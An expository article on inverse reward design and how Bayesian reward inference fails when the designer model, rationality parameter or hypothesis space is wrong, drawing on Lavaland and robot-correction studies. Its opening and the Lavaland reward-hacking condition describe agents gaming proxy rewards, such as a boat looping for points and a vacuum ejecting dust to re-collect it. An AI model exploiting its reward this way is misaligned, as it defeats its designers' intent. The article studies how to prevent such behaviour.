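# Misspecified designer models and the limits of Bayesian reward inference

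## How does an agent infer what its designer wanted from a reward function?

Bayesian reward inference is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for working out what a person wants from what they do, say or write. One branch starts from a written objective. An engineer usually sets the task of a robot or software agent with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can bring about. The agent then searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers often get the reward function wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the examples of a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so that it can collect more, and a racing boat in a video game that loops in place for points instead of winning. They propose that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence and use Bayes' rule to infer what the engineer wanted.

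To infer what its designer wanted, an agent needs a designer model, which is an assumption about how someone who wants one thing ends up writing a reward function for another. Real designers may not fit this model. When they don't, the agent can still complete the calculation, but its answer is wrong, and the form of the answer doesn't reveal the error.

### The pieces of the problem

In this literature, an environment is a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each time step. A trajectory is one complete run through the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as how many grass cells the robot crossed, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features, so choosing a reward function means choosing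 the weights.

The proxy reward is the function the designer wrote down. The true reward is the one that would capture what she wants, which she knows only implicitly, because she can recognise good behaviour but can't put numbers on it. Singh and colleagues had earlier defined the reward design problem, in which a designer picks, from a set of available reward functions, the one that makes an agent behave best by the true reward. They were interested in agents with limited abilities, which can perform better with a reward different from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead considered a limited designer and posed the inverse problem. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the task of recovering the true reward from the proxy and the environment for which the designer wrote it. *RDA* (2026) still uses the forward problem, building on Singh's formulation with an automated system that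 writes the reward function from an instruction.

The agent uses Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate true reward before the agent has seen the proxy. For each candidate, it then uses the designer model to compute the likelihood, which is the probability that a designer who wanted that reward would have written the proxy. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the agent's probabilities after seeing the proxy.

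Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is older and better known than IRD, infers what people want from their behaviour, for instance a driver's preferences from the routes she takes. In IRD, the observed behaviour is the designer writing a reward function.

### The assumption about designers

IRD assumes that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces behaviour of high true value in the training environment. By "training environment" the paper means the setting she had in mind and tested on. As a formula:

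P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the behaviour the proxy produces there)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the designer picks good proxies.

The assumption does not cover any other environment, which is why the method is cautious. Suppose the designer tests her robot only on grass and dirt. A reward that heavily penalises lava and a reward that ignores lava produce the same behaviour on her test map, so her choice of the second is no evidence against the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the agent's inference to the way people interpret ordinary speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener reasons about what else the speaker could have said, and an IRD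 agent reasons in the same way about the other reward functions the designer could have written.

The exponential form is older than IRD and goes back to Luce's axiom of choice in mathematical psychology. *LESS is More* (2020) explains that if an option's desirability grows exponentially with its reward, the axiom gives the rule that roboticists call the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the person chooses at random when β is zero and always takes the best option as β grows without limit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason for using the formula. If all we know about a person is that her choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that adds no further assumptions, and a larger shortfall corresponds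 to a lower β.

Researchers still use this model by default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making and notes that most methods hold β fixed. However, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that it captures an inability to optimise the true reward and does not model learning. A designer who finds out what she wants while adjusting the reward function therefore seems to require a different model.

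### What the normalising constant does

The formula above gives only proportions. To turn it into a probability, the agent must divide by a normalising constant, the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. A toy case with invented numbers shows how this constant affects the answer.

A training map has two routes to the target, a dirt track and a grass shortcut. The designer can choose between two proxy rewards, one that sends the agent along the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. She chooses the first. The agent considers three candidate true rewards and initially assigns them equal probability.

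| Candidate true reward | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Value of a lava cell | Posterior at β = 1 | Posterior at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours dirt, ignores lava | 2 | 0 | 0 | 46.8% | 49.9% |
| Favours dirt, penalises lava | 2 | 0 | −10 | 46.8% | 49.9% |
| Favours grass | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6.3% | 0.1% |

At β = 1, the probability that the designer writes the dirt proxy is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, under either of the first two candidates and about 0.12 under the third, the grass candidate. Raising β to 3 nearly rules out the grass candidate, but no value of β distinguishes the first two, because the training map provides no evidence about lava.

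Suppose a fourth candidate values the dirt route at 12 and the grass route at 10. Without the division, it would far outweigh the others because e¹² is so large. With the division, its likelihood is 0.88 again, so it gains nothing from valuing both routes highly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that shifting the features of every trajectory by the same amount leaves the posterior unchanged.

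The sum also depends on which proxies the agent believes were available. For the three candidates at β = 1, if ten proxies lead over the grass and only one along the dirt, the probability of the grass candidate drops from 6.3% to about 1.5%, because the designer passed over so many ways of getting the grass route. If instead ten proxies lead along the dirt and one over the grass, it rises to about 23%, because a careless designer would probably have chosen a dirt proxy anyway. The probabilities differ even though the designer wrote the same kind of proxy in both cases. *LESS is More* discusses this sensitivity as the duplicates problem of Luce's rule, in which adding a copy of an option distorts the probabilities. Reward functions are especially prone to this problem because so many of them lead to the same behaviour.

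### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

In a realistic problem the agent cannot compute the sum, because the designer could have written any of a vast number of proxies and the agent must solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. The simpler one is to sum over a random sample of proxies. They found that adding the candidate under consideration to the sample helped.

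The other borrows from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who inferred the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces. Their model gives equal probability to paths of equal reward, and makes a path exponentially more probable as its reward rises. IRD uses it as follows. The agent plans in the training environment with the proxy as its reward and records the average features of the resulting behaviour, written φ̃. It then scores each candidate weight vector w by

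[ exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ ]^β

where ξ runs over all the trajectories possible in the training environment. The expression in brackets is the likelihood of one expert demonstration with features φ̃. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing that demonstration β times. So the agent pretends that it received β demonstrations from the designer and runs ordinary IRL on them, and the better it takes her to be at reward design, the more demonstrations it pretends to have.

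On this reading, an agent with β = 50 treats a single reward function as fifty consistent pieces of evidence. The shortcut also changes the designer model by summing over trajectories instead of proxies. The agent now compares the behaviour the designer got with everything the robot could physically have done, including behaviour that no available proxy would have produced.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world called Lavaland. A robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, target cells and lava. Under the true reward, the robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test map has 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared a literal agent, which maximises the proxy, with agents that ran IRD using each of the two shortcuts,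 and measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

There were four conditions. In the two easy ones the robot has a separate indicator for each kind of terrain.

- In the side-effects condition the proxy carries an arbitrary weight on lava, since no weight there would have changed anything in training. The literal agent may drive straight through. The IRD agent has no reason to trust that weight.
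- In the reward-hacking condition the robot has two sensors, which agree throughout training. On the test map, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The IRD agent regards a reward built on either sensor as equally plausible, and heads for a target on which both agree.

The two harder conditions remove the indicators, and each kind of terrain instead produces noisy 50-dimensional readings. The designer, who has forgotten that lava exists, values a target cell at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In the raw-observations condition, she fits a linear reward directly to 1,000 sampled readings. In the classifier condition, she trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then assigns rewards to the labels.

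IRD kept the robot out of the lava far more reliably than literal optimisation in the easy conditions, and results were similar in the raw-observations condition. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The literal agent struggles because the classifier must label every lava cell, and on a map with several lava cells there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as "target". The IRD agent struggles because it reasons from behaviour produced by planning over labels, which are a non-linear function of the readings, while its candidate rewards are linear in the readings. It must find a linear reward that roughly reproduces the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

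The posterior represents the value of lava as unknown, but keeping the robot out of lava takes a separate step that uses this uncertainty. In these experiments, that step was risk-averse planning, which scores each route by the least favourable reward function in a sample drawn from the posterior. The researchers acknowledge the drawback that a robot planning this way will also steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold.

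In the Lavaland experiments, the researchers drew the proxies at random in the easy conditions and set the terrain values themselves in the hard ones. The experiments are therefore a fair test of what the inference does with a gap in a proxy, but not of whether engineers behave as the formula assumes. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) came closer to testing that in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several environments, and combined the results with the same likelihood formula. Across a grid-world task and a robot-arm task, participants needed on average 51.4% less time than when they wrote one function for all the environments at once. The resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret, the shortfall in true reward, on environments held back for testing. This is decent evidence that the model is usable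 with real people. However, the grid-world participants were matching a trajectory that the researchers had shown them, so the study does not cover people who are unsure what they want.

### Five inputs that can be wrong

The calculation takes five things as given besides the proxy itself. An error in any of them passes into the posterior.

1. The hypothesis space, meaning the set of candidate true rewards, together with the prior over it. If the true reward is missing, no amount of evidence can bring it in. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, note that this set need not match the set of proxies: a designer can write simple linear functions while the agent infers a complicated one. The prior has no special authority either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that a prior built into an agent is one more component its designer chose,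 and that anyone who assesses the agent should assess the prior along with it.
2. The choice set, here the proxies the designer could have written. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to many kinds of human feedback, from corrections to pressing an off switch, and warn that an agent which has to guess the set may guess wrong. In the toy case above, a different guess moved one candidate from 1.5% to 23%.
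3. The rationality parameter β. Mindermann and colleagues report that too low a value makes learning inefficient and that too high a value can lead to overfitting.
4. The assumed training environment. An agent that wrongly believes its designer tested on a map with lava will take the missing penalty as a sign that she doesn't mind lava. Some recent theory leaves this input out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment, whereas in IRD the dependence of the proxy on the training environment carries much of the information.
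5. The assumed planner, meaning the agent's belief about what behaviour the designer expected her proxy to produce. IRD supposes that she pictured a roughly optimal robot. If she was in fact testing a weak one that never found a loophole, a stronger agent may conclude that she had seen the loophole and approved of it.

### Limitations the 2017 paper names

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified much of this. Their rewards are linear, and they say that IRD cannot perform well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They note that if they had described the terrain in their own test by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear function of those values would have represented the true reward well. Linear rewards remain common. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026)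 describes them as a simplification that keeps reward inference tractable and explainable.

The other main reservation in "Inverse Reward Design" is that its single error model treats the designer's mistakes as independent random slips. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work. The forgotten lava was a systematic omission, and IRD coped with it only because the omission did no harm on the training map, so the model did not have to count it as a mistake. If a designer habitually underrates damage to grass and the training map is full of grass, the agent will usually mistake her habit for a preference. More evidence from her may not help. Ratner and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of proxies from separate environments, which assumes that, given the true reward, she wrote each proxy independently. If she has the same blind spot in five environments, the agent treats it as five independent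 pieces of evidence about what she wants.

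## Why does a wrong designer model make an agent confident instead of unsure?

An agent with a wrong designer model can become confident even when none of its candidate rewards explains the proxy well, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose an agent has two candidates with equal priors, and the proxy it received had a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.009 under the second. The posterior for the first candidate is 99%. If the two probabilities were 0.001 and 0.00001, the posterior would still be 99%, even though the agent might now have reason to doubt both candidates. The average probability of the proxy across the candidates is much lower in the second case, but the posterior doesn't reflect this because the agent divides by that average to make the posterior sum to one.

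Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical theory, describes the posterior as the distribution over the candidates that minimises the sum of two penalties, one for fitting the data badly and one for moving away from the prior. This minimum exists however badly every candidate fits. Jewson also says that the likelihood is almost never correct in real analyses, so Bayes' rule is ordinarily applied with a wrong one.

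### Two candidates and one proxy

A small example with invented numbers shows how much confidence a single proxy can produce. The agent considers two possible true rewards, A and B, equally likely at first. The designer can write either proxy A or proxy B. Each proxy leads to behaviour worth 1.0 under the reward with the same letter and 0.8 under the other. The designer writes proxy A.

The normalising constant is e^β + e^(0.8β) under both rewards, so it cancels. The odds in favour of reward A are therefore e^β / e^(0.8β), or e^(0.2β).

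| β the agent assumes | Odds for reward A | Posterior for reward A | How often the agent's favourite is right if the designer's real β is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 55% |
| 30 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% | 55% |

An agent that assumes β = 30 is almost certain that the proxy suits the designer's true reward. If her real β is 1, she writes such a proxy only 55% of the time, so the agent is wrong in 45% of cases. It can't discover its mistake from the proxy, which looks the same whether a careful or a careless designer wrote it.

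*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single choice can have this effect under the Boltzmann model generally. At β = 0 the agent learns nothing. As β grows without limit, the agent rules out every candidate under which another option would have been better than the person's choice. The proof covers these two extremes, not every value in between. If the person made a mistake, the true reward is among the candidates the agent rules out, and its likelihood falls exponentially as β rises. In the example, a designer who wants reward B and writes proxy A by mistake loses only 0.2 in value, yet the likelihood of reward B is 12% at β = 10 and 0.25% at β = 30. If the person chose perfectly, the true reward is always among the best-fitting candidates, whatever β the agent assumes.

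### One mistake counted five times

An agent with a correct β can also become overconfident if it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose β is 10 and the designer supplies proxies for five similar environments. She wrote one template, proxy A, and copied it four times. An agent that treats the five as independent multiplies five likelihood ratios of about 7.4, and its odds for reward A rise to about 22,000 to 1. But the designer made only one decision, so the evidence supports odds of only 7.4 to 1. She will have picked the wrong template about 12% of the time, but the agent puts the probability of a mistake at about 0.005%.

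An agent that saw one proxy and assumed β = 50 would arrive at the same odds. Overrating the designer and double-counting her work are different errors, but both multiply the exponent in the formula.

The independence assumption comes from existing methods, such as the one Ratner and colleagues used to combine proxies from separate environments. They also applied it when people wrote a single reward function for all five environments, multiplying its likelihoods across the environments as if the designer had arrived at the same function separately in each. Some of that extra weight is justified, because a reward function that works in five environments has passed five tests. But if the designer misjudged the penalty for grass, the agent also counts that mistake five times.

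Copying is an extreme case. Even when people start afresh each time, their habits affect everything they write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to later work. Classical statistics describes how such errors affect a posterior as evidence accumulates.

### Where the posterior settles

Suppose the designer wants reward B, but a habit leads her to write proxy A 70% of the time. The agent assumes β = 10, so it expects her to write proxy A 88% of the time if she wants reward A and 12% of the time if she wants reward B. Neither figure matches her actual rate of 70%, so the agent's model of her is misspecified, even though the reward she wants is among those the agent considers.

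Statisticians measure how far a candidate is from the real source of the data with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p(x) is the real probability of an observation x, and q(x) its probability under the candidate, the divergence is

KL = Σ p(x) × ln[ p(x) / q(x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. For this designer, the divergence is 0.12 for reward A and 0.92 for reward B. Her habit has made reward A the closer of the two.

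The difference between the divergences also determines how fast the agent becomes convinced. Each observation adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to the log odds, and the average addition equals that difference, here 0.8 per proxy. After ten proxies, seven of them proxy A, the odds are e^8, or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of the reward the designer doesn't want. After a hundred in the same proportion, they are e^80 to 1. A lower β would slow this down but not reverse it.

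Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove more generally that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior shrinks to the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the real distribution, provided there is only one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to models too flexible to describe with a finite list of parameters. KL divergence measures how closely a candidate matches the probabilities of the observations, so a candidate can be close in that sense and still be a poor guide to what the designer wants, as reward A is. Other theorems address how far the inferred reward can be from the true one.

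Collecting more data doesn't help. Jewson contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as more observations come in. The likelihood is applied again with every observation, so its errors accumulate.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior may end up confined to a set of several candidates and never settle within it. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that an agent in this situation usually doesn't stay undecided. They consider a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Both are equally wrong, and the tosses contain no information in favour of either. But the posterior odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and an excess of 12 either way is enough to take one hypothesis above 99%. Chance alone usually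 produces a bigger excess in 1,000 tosses, so only about 27% of datasets that size leave the posterior between 1% and 99%. At a million tosses, fewer than 1% do.

The same thing happens much faster in the reward example, because each proxy shifts the agent's beliefs more than a coin toss does. If the designer picked between proxies A and B at random, then after nine proxies at β = 10, the agent would be more than 99% sure of one reward or the other about half the time.

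Even when one hypothesis is better, it can take a long time to dominate the posterior. Yang and Zhu also compare 42% heads with 60% heads. The 42% hypothesis is closer to the truth and eventually dominates, but after 1,000 tosses the worse hypothesis still has a posterior above 99% in about 15% of datasets. This happens only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. With 40% and 42%, the better one dominates without this problem.

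Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a problem in their own field, biology. The first Bayesian calculation of an evolutionary tree gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999. Researchers have since calculated so many probabilities of 100% that they often print only the exceptions. Some of these results must be wrong, because different evolutionary models can give conflicting trees from the same data. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same pattern in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model often gets nearly all the probability even though other measures of fit show little difference between the models.

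The posterior doesn't always reach the closest candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to data whose true relationship was a flat line. Their model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but about half of the simulated points had no noise and lay exactly on the line. The flat line was among the candidates and had the smallest KL divergence, yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves that predicted badly. In a related test with a single large model, Bayesian inference did recover, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. They point out that the concentration theorems rely on stronger conditions than the theorems for correct models do. Their data were artificial, and they say that whether this occurs in real data needs further study.

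### Why the stated uncertainty is the wrong size

The posterior gives the agent both a most likely value for a quantity such as the penalty on grass and a range of plausible values. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. With a correct model and plenty of data, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that if the interval were recomputed on many fresh datasets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This is because the posterior approaches a normal curve whose width matches the sampling error, which is how much the best-fitting value varies from one dataset to the next.

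Kleijn and van der Vaart show that when the model is misspecified, the posterior still approaches a normal curve, centred near the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. But its width no longer matches the sampling error. In *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, Bochkina (2022) describes the two quantities that explain this mismatch.

- D is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the best-fitting value, that is, how sharply the fit worsens as one moves away from it.
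- V is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope at that value. It measures how much the observations really disagree about which way to move.

For a single parameter and n independent observations, the posterior variance is about 1/(nD), while the real variance of the best-fitting value is about V/(nD²). With several parameters, D and V are matrices, and the real variance is about D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n, where D⁻¹VD⁻¹ is called the sandwich covariance. The two variances agree when the model is correct, because D then equals V. They can differ when the model is wrong, because the posterior variance depends only on D, so the agent doesn't account for how much the data really vary.

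Kleijn and van der Vaart give a simple case in which an analyst estimates an average and assumes that individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really σ. Here D is 1 and V is σ². If σ is 3, the analyst's 95% intervals contain the right answer only about 49% of the time. More measurements don't raise this percentage, because the interval and the real error shrink at the same rate. Double-counting has a similar effect. If the analyst has the right standard deviation but enters every measurement five times, the 95% intervals contain the right answer about 62% of the time.

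A wrong designer model can also make an agent underconfident about some quantities. If σ is one half, the intervals are too wide and almost always contain the answer. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) likewise finds that the intervals can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the real distribution. An agent that underrates its designer will be too unsure of what she wants. Overconfidence is likelier when designers have habits and reuse their work, because the agent then treats repeated choices as independent evidence.

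Tempering weakens Bayesian updates, partly to correct the width of the posterior. Correcting the width would still leave the posterior centred on the wrong reward.

### How much of this applies to a single proxy?

The concentration theorems and the sandwich formula apply to many observations, but an IRD agent often has only one proxy. Even with one proxy, inference doesn't check whether the designer model fits, an inflated β makes the agent overconfident, and a mistake by the designer exponentially penalizes the true reward.

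The large-sample results have a counterpart for a single proxy when the agent acts as if it had received β demonstrations, because β then replaces the number of observations. As β rises, the posterior narrows around the reward that best explains those imagined demonstrations, with a width roughly proportional to 1/√β. An agent that assumes β = 40 instead of 10 therefore reports about half as much uncertainty. The designer's actual error stays the same, because she still wrote only one reward function.

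This narrowing affects only what can be learned from the training map, so the agent stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start. It becomes falsely confident about things the designer did test, such as how much grass is worth crossing to save time.

Risk-averse planning offers less protection against errors of that kind. The planner in the Lavaland experiments could only guard against rewards that appeared in its sample from the posterior. Suppose the designer in the two-candidate example wants reward B but has written proxy A by mistake, and the agent draws fifty rewards from its posterior. The sample will almost certainly include reward B at β = 10, but has only about a 12% chance of including it at β = 30. If reward B is missing from the sample, the agent plans as if it did not exist.

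## What happens when the true reward is not among the candidates?

An agent with an accurate designer model can still become sure of the wrong reward if the right one is missing from its hypothesis space. This could happen in Lavaland if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, the case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about. Lavaland has four kinds of terrain, but a linear reward over three colour values has only three weights. Once those weights fit dirt, grass and target cells, they also determine the value of lava, even if the designer values lava differently.

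### Lava in the middle of the scale

Suppose the robot's camera measures only brightness, which is 0.2 for dark soil, 0.5 for lava and 0.8 for pale sand. The true reward for a step is +1 on soil, −10 on lava and +1 on sand. The agent's candidates are all the rewards of the form a + b × brightness. Because 0.5 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, every candidate assigns lava exactly the average of its rewards for soil and sand, so none of them matches the true reward.

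The designer tests the robot on a map of soil and sand, and her proxy treats the two alike. The posterior then favours candidates that value them about equally, such as these three:

| Reward for one step | Soil (0.2) | Lava (0.5) | Sand (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate that slightly favours sand | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Candidate that values both equally | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Candidate that slightly favours soil | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
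| Lowest value among the three | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| True reward | 1 | −10 | 1 |

The agent is certain about the reward for lava but slightly unsure about the rewards for the terrain the designer tested. Risk-averse planning makes this worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their planner was more robust when it took the worst case separately at each step, so that a different candidate could supply the lowest value each time. Such a planner scores soil and sand at 0.8 and lava at 1.0, so it prefers lava. The researchers also measured rewards against a reference point, such as the average terrain of the training map. If that map is half soil and half sand, lava equals the reference under all three candidates, while soil and sand each fall below it under one candidate, so the planner still prefers lava.

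Drawing a larger sample from the posterior doesn't help. The lowest value that any linear candidate gives lava can't be lower than the average of the lowest values for soil and sand. Worst-case planning protects a robot when its candidates give a terrain different values, but the values that linear candidates give lava can't vary more than those they give soil and sand, the terrains on either side of it on the scale.

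In the harder Lavaland conditions, the robot had no lava detector either, but its readings had 50 dimensions. Fitting three familiar kinds of terrain barely constrained the 50 weights. Some of the remaining candidates penalised lava heavily and others didn't, so the planner could react to the difference.

In the brightness example, more evidence from the designer can push the agent further in the wrong direction. Suppose she shows the agent a map with four lava cells between the start and the target, and leads it around them over four cells of soil and four of sand. Under the true reward, the detour is worth +8 and the direct route −40. Under any linear candidate, the detour is worth eight times the value of a lava cell and the direct route four times. The detour is therefore better only if lava has a positive value, so the agent takes her choice of route as evidence that lava is good.

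### A prior of zero

Bayes' rule can't add a missing reward to the list of candidates, because it only multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood. If a candidate has a prior of one in a million and every new proxy favours it ten to one over the rest, the agent gives it even odds after six proxies and 99% after eight. A reward left out of the hypothesis space in effect has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever proxies the agent sees.

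Engineers can rule out the possibility that lava is bad through their choice of features, usually without realizing it. Leaving a feature out of a linear reward is the same as including it with a weight known to be zero. A robot with no feature for its distance from people therefore behaves as if it were certain that nobody minds how close it comes.

### Robots corrected for reasons they can't represent

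Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people who push it as it moves. The robot compares the path it had planned with the path that results from the push, and adjusts its reward:

new weights = old weights + α × (features after the push − features before it)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, but does have one for distance from the table, and the push also lowers the arm a little, the robot learns that she wants the cup nearer the table.

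The researchers first recorded single pushes from 12 people, who were trying to change the robot arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then removed features from the robot's list and repeated the calculation. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the other features enough to cause substantial unintended learning.

In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected the robot while it learned. In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. The researchers compared the standard rule above with one that discounts pushes the robot can't explain. With a feature missing, the standard rule led to significantly more regret (p = 0.001), measured as the gap between the features of the desired path and those of the robot's path. With the feature present, the two rules did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also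 rated the standard rule worse for unintended learning, on questions such as whether they had to undo their own corrections. They did not rate it significantly worse at completing the task, so the harm was mainly in changes they had not intended.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows one such side effect. The robot had no feature for the angle of the cup, so when people pushed its arm to keep the cup upright, it kept changing the weight it gave to distance from the table, and its path began to oscillate.

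The same study found a more misleading case, in which a feature the robot had could stand in for the one it lacked. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping a cup of coffee away from their own bodies. The robot considered 19 reward functions, built from three features: efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. From one starting position, none of the 19 explained the demonstrations, and the posterior stayed spread across the candidates. From another position, some people's paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop. After one such path, the robot was highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop, even though it was adjusting β according to how well its candidates fitted the demonstrations.

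Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the robot's confidence fell, but the laptop explanation remained slightly more probable. The robot needed examples in which the two features were not correlated, which a designer who tests in only one environment may never supply.

### What a broader hypothesis space costs

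The obvious remedy is to consider more rewards. In the brightness example, the agent could add a curved term to each candidate:

a + b × brightness + c × (brightness − 0.2) × (brightness − 0.8)

The new term is zero on soil and sand, and on lava it subtracts 0.09c. The true reward is now among the candidates, with c at about 122. But the training map contains only soil and sand, so the posterior for c is the same as the prior. Suppose the prior for c is a normal distribution centred on zero, the robot already values soil and sand at 1, and its planner uses the worst of 50 samples. The robot's behaviour then depends on the width of the prior.

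| Standard deviation of the prior for c | Typical worst-case value of lava |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | −1 |
| 100 | −19 |

The robot treats lava much like soil under the narrowest prior, but would make a long detour to avoid it under the widest. Nothing the designer wrote favours one of these priors over another, so the robot's safety depends on a prior width that an engineer had to choose without evidence.

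A wide prior also makes the robot avoid every unfamiliar terrain of that brightness, whether it is lava or gold. The more freely the candidates can vary, the more things the robot avoids. If unfamiliar cells are scattered at random on a large grid, a robot that moves in four directions and refuses to enter them can't cross the grid once they make up more than about 41% of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which measures rewards against its starting state will try to stay where it is when the posterior gives little information about the alternatives. They count this as an advantage, but such a robot would seldom move in a world with many new things.

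Computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Bobu and colleagues got 19 candidates by setting each of three weights to 0, 0.5 or 1 and merging those that differed only in scale. The same grid gives 58,025 candidates for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. An agent can sample candidates instead of listing them all, but a larger space is harder to cover, so worst-case planning is more likely to miss the true reward.

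A broader space also requires more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to rule out every wrong candidate. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who demonstrates carrying a cup around a laptop. A robot that learns directly from raw positions could equally conclude that she likes to keep the cup upright or that she likes curved paths. Because a flexible space nearly always contains some explanation for what a person did, a robot can easily mistake a missing reward for ordinary human noise. In the 2020 study, Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with detecting misspecification in expressive spaces.

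### Teaching or proposing the missing feature

Researchers have therefore tried to start with a small hypothesis space and extend it when it proves too small. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020), a robot that can't explain a person's correction asks the person to teach it the missing feature. To teach distance from a laptop, the person moves the robot's arm away from a starting point above the laptop, and repeats this in several directions. The robot assumes the feature weakens steadily along each path, and trains a small neural network to reproduce that pattern.

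The 2022 study tested the method on three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The researchers compared it with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, using 27 raw coordinates and the known features. The network received more data, since an average demonstration contained about 61 states and an average lesson about 31. The robot that learned the missing feature separately still learned a reward that generalised better across its workspace. People who knew the algorithm gave the lessons in these tests, and the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator.

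*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared the method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* with a learner that combines demonstrations, corrections, and preferences and needs no separate lessons about features. With a simulated human, the combined learner did better whenever a feature was missing, even though the human first gave the feature-learning robot ten lessons for each missing feature. Asking a person to teach a feature may therefore not always be the best use of their time.

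Two recent methods use language to identify the relevant features. *Masked IRL* (2025) starts from a broad reward model and has a language model read the person's instruction and mark which parts of the robot's input matter. With simulated preferences, this matched or beat a model that received the instruction as an extra input and tended to overfit to accidental correlations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, because it assumes people hold steady the features they care about and have shown clearly. The robot then names the doubtful features in plain language and asks for demonstrations of them, which recovers the reward better than random questions do. Both methods make better use of what the robot already measures, but neither adds new measurements, so a robot that measures only brightness still could not learn from them that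 lava exists.

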